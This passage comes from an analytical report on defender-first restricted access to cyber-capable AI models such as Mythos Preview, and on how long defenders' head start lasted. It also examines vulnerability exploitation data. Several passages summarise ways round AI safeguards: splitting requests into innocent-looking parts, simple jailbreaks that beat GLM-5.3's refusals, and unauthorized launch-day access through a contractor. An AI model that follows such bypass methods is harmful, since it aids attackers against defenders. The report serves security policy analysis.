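Even without results, UPGRADE shows how long such a program takes to set up. ARPA-H launched it two years before Mythos Preview appeared, yet some teams were only starting after the first Glasswing partners had found thousands of flaws. If a government waits for a dangerous model before preparing hospitals, setting up the program will probably take the whole head start.

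### Who chooses the defenders

AI companies still make most of the decisions about access. The US government's best-documented role in vetting users is taking part in the reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Its other formal role is reviewing models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 creating a voluntary framework in which developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release.

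Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the government should do much more. They point out that AI companies can't see classified intelligence about threats, and that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the programs than large technology firms. They propose a task force to identify the most important systems, and then agreements with developers to guarantee continued access for the agencies and companies that protect those systems.

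They also note that commercial partners cannot cover software that some agencies run and the government itself is responsible for maintaining. Glasswing's partners search commercial and open-source code, so flaws in these government programs will remain unless the government looks for them.

#### Allied governments and agencies

Before its June expansion, Glasswing consisted mostly of large American companies. OpenAI has proposed extending Trusted Access to allied democratic partners over time, and ENISA has already used OpenAI's models to check EU software. Ee and Kraprayoon support access for allies but argue that allies need adapted tools and engineers as much as American operators do.

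Foreign defenders also have to plan for interruptions like the American suspension of Mythos 5, and countries outside the American alliance system may never get access. *Asymmetry by Design* advises developers to consider an applicant's location, owners and suppliers, and any ties to hostile countries. This is a reasonable precaution against espionage, but a hospital in an excluded country may run the same software as one in Ohio, and it would have to rely on whatever fixes its suppliers provide.

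#### A complaint from hospitals

Hospital executives were among those who complained about being left out. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said that health care appeared to be missing from Glasswing's list of partners. He wanted AI companies to bring in both hospitals and the companies that write their software. He added that hospitals would struggle to buy advanced tools themselves because they have thin profit margins and slow purchasing rules.

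Anthropic partly answered this complaint in June by adding health care organizations. Many of the new partners were suppliers whose code runs in critical infrastructure, so a typical hospital still benefited only when its suppliers fixed their software. Other executives were already planning for this. UNC Health, in North Carolina, was arranging faster maintenance with its clinical staff while it waited for its suppliers' updates.

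Advance warning of a large batch of patches may be more useful to a hospital in that position than access to the model. Anthropic at first made its partners sign nondisclosure agreements, which could have prevented such warnings. By the time Becker's Hospital Review reported the complaints, Anthropic had begun letting partners share findings with other organizations.

### What restricted access costs

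Ee and Kraprayoon admit that restricting access makes it hard to check developers' claims, including Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a major advance. They reply to critics of restricted access that society should use the head start to prepare, but preparing doesn't make those claims easier to check. If anything, it makes independent testing more important, because a government might spend large sums based on a company's description of its own model. In their 2025 report, Ee and colleagues also urged companies to be open about how they decide who gets access, which would let outsiders judge at least that part of a program.

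The advantage for large companies is harder to avoid. A firm with early access can secure its products sooner and develop new ones while its competitors wait. Independent researchers are also at a disadvantage. Their field has long valued openness because flaws are easier to find when more people can look for them. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that favoring some defenders may raise antitrust problems but leaves them for others to study.

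The differential access proposal has a better answer here, since adapted tools and on-site engineers would help organizations that could never qualify for the model. But one option it gives for deciding whom to help first is to start with companies that already have many customers. The biggest suppliers would then benefit again, and a small hospital would be protected only if it could afford their services. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that security companies may struggle to offer affordable protection if the models are too expensive to run. Public money for hospitals, or a requirement that companies with early access serve poor customers at low prices, would reduce the unfairness more directly.

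Restricting access also keeps a general-purpose model from people who want it for unrelated work, such as medical research. A public version with safeguards, such as Fable 5, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Ee and Kraprayoon accept the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. Their argument therefore justifies a restriction only while someone is using that time. If hospitals get no help installing patches, keeping a model from the public for another six months delays its benefits and may leave the hospitals almost as exposed as before. Ee and Kraprayoon don't say how to tell when defenders have prepared enough to end a restriction, and they leave it to society to decide which capabilities justify one.

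## How long the head start lasted after April 2026

Restricting Mythos Preview could help defenders only until attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI released a similar model 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, but with safeguards that limited its use for attacks. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing took four to five months to appear, and one that matched it on everything may have taken longer.

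| Date in 2026 | Days since April 7 | Event | Who could use the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, and a small group without permission |
| April 23 | 16 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| May 7 | 30 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
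| July 16 | 100 | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, with open weights due by July 27 | Anyone, on their own computers |
| August | 116–146 | Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3 | Anyone, on their own computers |

### A rival in 16 days

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, Axios reported in early May. A difference of one attempt in ten is very weak evidence of which model is better, and The Decoder noted that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on individual expert-level tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts in May, so Anthropic may have regained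 a modest lead.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. Two companies made the same jump within weeks of each other, which suggests that it came from methods and computing power the leading developers shared rather than from something only Anthropic knew, so any lead it gave is unlikely to last.

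GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's exclusivity by letting companies outside Glasswing search their own code with a model of similar ability. Attackers gained much less, because the public version refused to write a working exploit and OpenAI relaxed that limit only for verified users. An attacker could still try to trick the model or split a job into innocent-looking parts, but each request went through OpenAI's servers, where the company could block it and close the account. Test scores don't always reflect these limits on attackers. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared models in July, they switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

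Fable 5 had a similar effect in June, only a week after Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer, itself included, with strong enough safeguards for such a release. The US government later suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but however long the suspension lasted, it can't have done much to extend the head start, because GPT-5.5 came from another company and attackers had never had full use of Fable 5. Defenders probably lost more, since the order also covered Mythos 5, the model reserved for them.

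### Unauthorized access on launch day

Some people outside the program used Mythos Preview itself, without waiting for a rival model. On the day of the announcement, a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel gained access by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

According to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg investigation, the group gained access with the help of a member who was a contractor for Anthropic. It also drew on information about the company's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had used the model continuously since the release and still had access. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

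Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. The other details come from Bloomberg. The April accounts don't show what the group asked the model to do, whether anyone else got in the same way, or how the investigation ended.

The incident shows that a partner's own security may matter little if an outsider can get in through a contractor. Defenders still kept their head start over attackers in general. The group apparently used the model where it was running and did not copy its parameters, so Anthropic could cut off access once it learned of the problem.

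### How far behind open-weight models are

No developer can do that with an open-weight model once people have copies. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones therefore helps estimate when attackers would get an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview.

AISI measures this lag by counting the months between the releases of a closed model and an open model that scores about the same. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It gave less weight to the simulated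 attacks because it had fewer of them.

Other estimates are close to this. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a slightly longer one from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index of cyber ability compiled by the research organization Epoch AI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited newer AISI reporting.

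| Estimate | Lag in months |
| --- | --- |
| AISI, for models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Strait, June 2026 | 5–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| NCSC, December 2026 | 4–6 |

The lag is shorter than it was in 2025, but the 2026 estimates overlap too much to show whether it is still shrinking. A lag of four to seven months from April 7 would end between August 7 and November 7. AISI warned against using its result to predict such dates, because open models might not make as large a jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

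#### Kimi K3 in July

The next open model seemed to justify that warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Kimi K3 finished one of its ten attempts. Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who has their own copy of the model, because they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time. However, AISI's simulated network has no defenders, and on a real network the failed attempts might set off an alarm.

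The gap was wider in exploit writing. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best American models were able to run their own code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, which closed models had begun to solve only in early 2026. But it solved none of Irregular's harder tasks, which involve looking for vulnerabilities in real software.

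One possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness is that safeguards slow down rival developers as well as attackers. An American official had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about attacks, because Anthropic blocks the most dangerous requests. If this did hold back Chinese models, the effect was brief.

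### GLM-5.3 in August

GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), did much better. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) when Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had done so in 56 of 410 (14%). These rates are too close to show a real difference.

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw, so a good score doesn't prove that the model can find new ones. In a separate test, Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. With a smaller version of the model, they turned two published flaws into a working exploit for $20.40. It took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work.

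*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's report on these tests, concludes that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Users can also alter the model itself to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its ability.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since Zhipu AI is a competitor and the result supports Anthropic's case for restricting such models. But CAISI had already found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and it leads the open models on Epoch AI's index.

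That index doesn't quite support Anthropic's conclusion. It puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before August, which means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is especially good at writing exploits and weaker at other cyber work. Another test suggests that attackers without a leading closed model were still at a disadvantage in October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that leading models adapted a difficult exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models the company tested could not.

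So the head start probably lasted four to five months for exploit writing. If Epoch's lag holds for other cyber work, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between early October and early November, six to seven months after April 7. Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 26, 2026) that restricting Mythos was becoming pointless. At that time, the best open model was still only about as good as the closed models of February or earlier. Uren was right about the trend, but defenders had at least another month to use their lead.

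#### Anthropic's forecast

On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027, possibly without safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.3 arrived two to three months after the forecast, and by September Anthropic considered it comparable.

Anthropic's forecast was about "many" companies, so one early model doesn't prove it wrong. But an attacker needs only one unrestricted model, so defenders needed to know when the first would appear. A company that planned its repairs around the earliest date in that forecast would have been at least three months late.

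Having the model doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, since little seemed to have changed after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October, after a series of serious vulnerabilities came to light, he was less comfortable calling that outcome "fine." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still maintained that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For instance, a criminal with a browser exploit also has to get people to visit a malicious website.

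### One flaw against the clock

Whether four or five months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can finish a repair. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in someone else's software ten days after getting the model:

| Step | Day | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partner finds the flaw | 10 | Assumed |
| The partner checks it and reports it | 24 | Assumed to take 14 days |
| The maintainer releases a patch | 38 | Two weeks, the average Anthropic gives for a serious flaw |
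| Users install the patch | 68–98 | Assumed to take 30–60 days |

The repair takes 58 to 88 days from discovery to installation. Subtracting that from the length of the head start gives the last day on which a partner could find a flaw and still have the repair installed in time:

| End of the head start | Day | Result for the flaw found on day 10 | Last useful day, if installation takes 30 days | Last useful day, if it takes 60 |
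| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of Fable 5 | 63 | 5–35 days too late | 5 | None |
| GLM-5.3, if released on August 1 | 116 | 18–48 days to spare | 58 | 28 |
| GLM-5.3, if released on August 31 | 146 | 48–78 days to spare | 88 | 58 |
| Six months, assumed | 180 | 82–112 days to spare | 122 | 92 |

A 63-day head start is almost useless at these speeds, even for a partner that finds a flaw in the second week. But that limit matters only for attackers who could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The GLM-5.3 rows are more realistic, and they show that the early weeks counted most. Even if GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, a partner had to find a flaw by early July for the repair to be installed in time, or by early June if users were slow to install it. The 150 organizations that joined in June had therefore already missed most of the useful period.

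These figures are optimistic for open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November, but pessimistic for a company like Cloudflare, which fixes its own service.

#### After the patch is public

The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the patch on day 38, which was safer to assume in April than in autumn. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before it ships the update to users. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model worked back from published fixes to an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a web page. The attack worked on six recent versions of the browser.

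Firefox updates itself quickly, so most other products are probably more exposed. For flaws patched after August, defenders no longer have a head start during the 30 to 60 days it takes to install the fix, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 may be able to start working on an attack the day the fix becomes public.

#### A slower case: PHP2Shell

Two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, took ten to twelve weeks to patch after discovery, compared with four weeks in the worked example. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws and had working exploits in early August, using leading AI models through OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. The patch came out on October 21.

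The flaws didn't stay secret that long. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently, so at least three teams knew about them before the patch. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that details of the exploit leaked before the patch was ready. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, four days before they became public, but couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them.

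Defenders had the better models throughout, but attackers were trying the exploit before any website owner could install a fix. Better models may still have helped defenders indirectly. Each target needs its own version of the PHP exploit, and Hacktron's open models failed to produce one, so attackers without a leading model probably found it harder to break in.

### The next head start

Glasswing's members still had a head start over attackers when GLM-5.3 appeared, because Anthropic had already developed Mythos 5. Each restricted model gives defenders a new head start, but only on the flaws that only the newer model can find. They no longer have a head start on unfixed flaws that Mythos Preview could find.

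The next period may involve models that can break into networks with strong defenses. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no deliberate way in. On December 1, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, first released in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models had their safeguards off and faced no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

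The NCSC expects open models with similar abilities during 2027. A lag of four to six months from Astra's release would put them between January and March, so defenders who began using Astra in September had already used up about half of their head start, or more, when the NCSC gave its advice. Help Net Security reports that the advice includes patching within hours. In the worked example, installing the patch within a day would close the flaw on day 39 instead of between days 68 and 98, and even a 63-day head start would then be long enough to close any flaw found by day 34. But users can't install a patch until there is one, and PHP's users had to wait more than two months after Calif built its first exploits.

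## Have attackers lost ground? What the exploitation data can show

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, so in absolute terms they have not lost ground. Defender-first access may still have helped, because attackers might have exploited even more flaws without it. The published data can't show whether it did, mainly because nobody has compared the software these programs covered with similar software they left out.

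### Why a count of flaws doesn't measure the balance

The balance shifts toward defense only if attackers succeed less often, or need more resources for each success, than they would have without the programs. Fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it.

Vulnerability discoveries have increased. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs published by notable organizations in June and about 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. It could mean that defenders fixed five times as many vulnerabilities, but it could also mean that attackers now have descriptions of many vulnerabilities that would otherwise have stayed unnoticed for years.

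Record keeping also affects the counts. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarizes a mid-year update from FIRST, an association of security response teams, in which CVEs were more than 46% above the original forecast. FIRST's forecasters attributed the rise partly to AI and partly to changes in how people report flaws.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can mislead as well. Suppose researchers publish 5,000 flaws in one month and attackers exploit 15 of them, or 0.30%. In a later month, researchers publish 10,000 and attackers exploit 20, or 0.20%. The share has fallen by a third even though attackers are exploiting five more flaws.

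The effect may also vary by type of attacker. Lohn distinguishes states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. Making browser exploits more expensive might stop a small criminal group but barely inconvenience an intelligence service. The main exploitation counts from 2026 combine all these types.

### VulnCheck's figures

VulnCheck adds a CVE to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities when evidence first appears that someone has used it in a real attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 additions between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs rose 45% over the same period. The ratio of newly exploited CVEs to newly published ones therefore fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

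That ratio is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 were old. The longer edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives their ages:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a day, before publication, or CVE unpublished | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
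| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

For 304 of the 495 flaws (61%), the first evidence of exploitation came more than a month after publication. If a Glasswing partner patched a flaw in May 2026, attackers might not use it until 2027, so a count that ends in June can't show whether the patch helped. Attackers seem to be getting faster, as the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

Garrity also combined his own list of Anthropic's findings with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The combined list had 1,061 flaws found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Since this is close to the comparison rate of 1.4%, he concluded that the data don't suggest attackers are more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others.

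The two percentages measure different things, though. The 14 all come from the list of 1,061, while the 495 are divided by the CVEs published in the half-year but include flaws published years earlier. A better comparison uses the roughly 200 CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. VulnCheck's ratio implies that about 35,000 CVEs were published in the half-year, so the early exploitation rate was about 0.6%. By that measure, attackers exploited AI-found flaws about twice as often as others. Some of the 1,061 had probably been public for longer than a month, which would explain part of the gap.

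By November 9, VulnCheck had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic, using CVE records, security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own ledger. Attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Two cases can't support much of a conclusion, though Garrity takes the low rate as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. At a rate of 0.6%, one would expect two or three of the 442 to be exploited. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%.

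One of the two is the Ghost flaw, which Claude found seven weeks before Glasswing began. The sample also leaves out nearly everything the partners found in their own code.

### Google's figures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which uses data from January 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

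An editorial in the Times Leader cites this low percentage as one reason to think defenders have at least a temporary advantage, but doesn't mention that the number of exploited flaws rose. Google recorded 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18. Among flaws that Google itself rates high-risk, attackers exploited 28 in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month.

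Google attributes most of the growth to n-days, flaws that already have a public description and a patch. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as suggesting that attackers may be using AI to compare product versions and read patches. If so, attackers are exploiting the patch gap, which would limit what Glasswing and similar programs can achieve.

An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days. Google considers such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

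Pogorelec (2026) reports even faster exploitation in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, using third-quarter figures from the security company Rapid7. In VulnCheck's first-half data, only 39% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. Attackers may have sped up over the summer, but the two companies probably also track different sets of flaws.

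### Four lists, four totals

The number of exploited flaws depends heavily on who is counting. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* compares its own list with that of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for the same half-year that VulnCheck covered:

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 |
| Flashpoint | January–June | 239 |
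| CISA | January–June | 82 |
| Google | January–August | 141 |

VulnCheck runs what it calls canaries, real vulnerable computers that it watches for attacks. They recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws on its list, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report at least one of the 495. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was first most often. A third of the flaws concern WordPress and other systems for running websites. Garrity links an earlier jump in exploited flaws, in 2024, to WordPress security companies starting to assign many more CVEs.

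Trends within one list are therefore more informative than totals. Cisco Talos (2026) found that known exploited flaws grew 13%, close to VulnCheck's 10%, and also described this as fairly flat compared with the growth in CVEs. Nearly half of the exploited flaws Talos was tracking in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

### The flaws organizations leave open

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study looked at how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop reports that the organizations fully fixed only 26% of those flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

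The programs can't have caused this decline, because the data run from November 2024 to October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), before the surge in AI vulnerability research (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*). The figures describe the conditions in place when Glasswing's patches arrived.

Under those conditions, organizations seem able to repair only a fixed number of flaws a year. According to CPO Magazine, they had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before. An organization that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39. This rough calculation treats all the organizations as one, but it suggests that they worked as fast as before and fell behind because they had more flaws to fix. If so, the surge of patches in the summer of 2026 probably lowered the share fixed again, except for software that updates itself.

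### Why attackers have used so few of the flaws

Programs like Glasswing could explain the low exploitation rate if fixes arrived in time. That seems plausible for Firefox, which updates itself, and for services like Cloudflare's, but unlikely for most other software, given Verizon's numbers and the small share of Anthropic's open-source findings with a known patch.

Another possibility is that the flaws were of little use to attackers. Attackers have always ignored the vast majority of published flaws, and a criminal who already has a reliable way into a common firewall doesn't need another one. Most of the vulnerabilities reported to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs, which fits this explanation too. However, Google found that half of the flaws it identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this largely reflects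 where researchers point their AI agents, but such flaws are valuable to attackers whoever finds them.

Attackers may also have lacked the capability, at least until capable open-weight models appeared in August. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the accounts may not be typical, because Anthropic chose ones it had enough detail about. Of these users, 67% wanted help writing malicious software and 65% wanted help hiding it. Only 6.5% used Claude to move through a victim's network.

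So attackers were getting more out of ordinary models, but mostly for preparation. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an exception, the first attacker the company has identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker was planning a large campaign, which Google may have prevented by discovering the exploit first. Lack of capability also explains little about n-days, since several groups had a working attack on BeyondTrust within a week.

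Finally, attacks may have gone unseen. Zero-day exploitation had risen only from eight cases a month to 11, and Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested two possible reasons to ITPro. AI models might not yet be good enough to find important zero-days on a large scale, or states and exploit brokers might be finding them and keeping quiet. He thought the second less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. The lists differ widely, however, which shows that any single observer misses much of the exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also described spies who in 2025 stole what may have been source code from software companies. They could search it for new flaws without anyone noticing.

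The explanations predict different things, so researchers could tell them apart:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Fixes arrived in time | Many failed attacks on patched systems, and successful ones on systems without the patch |
| The flaws were of little use | Few attacks even on unpatched systems, and experts who struggle to build a reliable exploit |
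| Attackers lacked the capability | More attacks on the same flaws once a capable open-weight model is available |
| Attacks went unseen | Traces of earlier attacks when investigators search old logs for newly published flaws |

Zero-day exploitation jumped to 22 cases in August, the month GLM-5.3 came out, which is weak evidence for the third prediction. This is only one month of data, and some of those attackers must have started work before the model was available. Google's researchers warn that a single campaign or a large batch of disclosures can change the monthly figures.

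More than one explanation could be true at once. Fixes may have protected browsers, while website plugins went unpatched and attackers ignored minor bugs in libraries. Researchers would therefore need to run the checks separately for each kind of software.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw, even promptly and with the fix well installed, changes nothing for an attacker who would never have found it. Researchers use the term "rediscovery" for cases where a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of how often this happens.

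*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. For a given stockpile, other people had found and made public about 5.7% of the underlying flaws after a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws get a second independent discoverer within a year.

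The methods explain much of the gap. Ablon and Bogart could detect a second discovery only if someone made it public, so they missed any that other governments or criminals kept to themselves. Their source may also have kept flaws it expected to stay hidden. Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many people search for flaws, some for rewards, and looked at reports that would never have been disclosed separately to the public. Neither team could observe attackers directly, and both studied a period when people did most of the searching.

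The difference matters a great deal for these programs. If defenders fix 1,000 flaws, someone else would have found about 57 of them within a year by RAND's estimate, or 150 to 200 by the other. Most of those finders would be honest researchers, and attackers don't use everything they find. If attackers would have found 20% of the flaws and used 5% of those, the fixes prevented them from exploiting ten flaws, which could still be well worth the effort if one of the ten was in Windows.

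AI has probably raised the rate at which different teams find the same flaws. At least three teams found the serious PHP flaws before the patch came out. Anthropic's growing number of duplicates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they are repeats among its own findings rather than flaws that others also found.

The duplicates make up 23% of the ledger, so Anthropic's models often find the same flaw more than once. This makes it more likely that an attacker with a similar model would find it too. But the 23% isn't a rediscovery rate, because two crashes with a single cause also count as a duplicate, even if they came from the same search. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of rediscovery, although a maintainer can remove a flaw by accident while rewriting old code.

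Anthropic could measure rediscovery directly. It could take 100 confirmed flaws that are still secret, give GLM-5.3 the same code and a budget that a criminal group could afford, and count how many the model finds. If the model found 30, fixing all 100 would take 30 flaws away from an attacker using it. The other 70 fixes would prepare for better models. The flaws have to be secret because published ones might be in GLM-5.3's training data.

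### A test that nobody has run

Researchers can use rediscovery rates to estimate how many attacks the fixes might have prevented, but they would need a comparison group to find out whether attackers actually succeeded less often. The following test is an original proposal, and its numbers are invented.

The test would compare software from three groups: the roughly 50 organizations that joined Glasswing in April, the about 150 that joined in June, and firms that did not join. Researchers would match the outside firms to members by type of product, number of users and history of attacks. For each group's products, they would count the flaws that attackers first exploited in the six months before April and those first exploited from July to December. The count would include n-days as well as zero-days, because a program that publishes many patches may cause some n-day attacks.

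| Newly exploited flaws per 100 products | October 2025–March 2026 | July–December 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April entrants | 40 | 44 | +10% |
| June entrants | 30 | 36 | +20% |
| Similar firms outside | 20 | 30 | +50% |

Attackers exploited 44 of the April entrants' flaws, which was more than before but 27% fewer than the 60 expected if the number had risen by 50%, as it did outside the program. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the program failed. For the June entrants, the number was 20% below the expected 45. The larger reduction for the April entrants, who had access for two months longer, is consistent with access helping.

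This result depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. If attackers would have added ten flaws to every group, rather than increasing each group by 50%, the April entrants would have reached 50 and the reduction would be only 12%. Researchers should therefore check which assumption fits earlier years and choose it before they see the results.

Chance is a bigger problem. With 100 products in each group, the 95% range around the 27% runs from 64% fewer exploited flaws to 49% more, so the test would show almost nothing. With 1,000 products in each, the range narrows to between 8% and 41% fewer, but the April and outside groups would then need 1,340 exploited flaws between them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in all software in 2025. Adding the first half of 2026 gives 1,379 in eighteen months. Exploited flaws are too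 rare to be the only measure, so researchers would also have to count successful break-ins, perhaps from the records of insurers and the firms that investigate attacks.

#### Where the test could go wrong

Anthropic chose companies that make widely used software. Such companies attract more attacks and usually have better security teams, so they might have improved faster than others even without Mythos Preview. Comparing the chosen companies with others over several earlier years would show whether their trends already differed.

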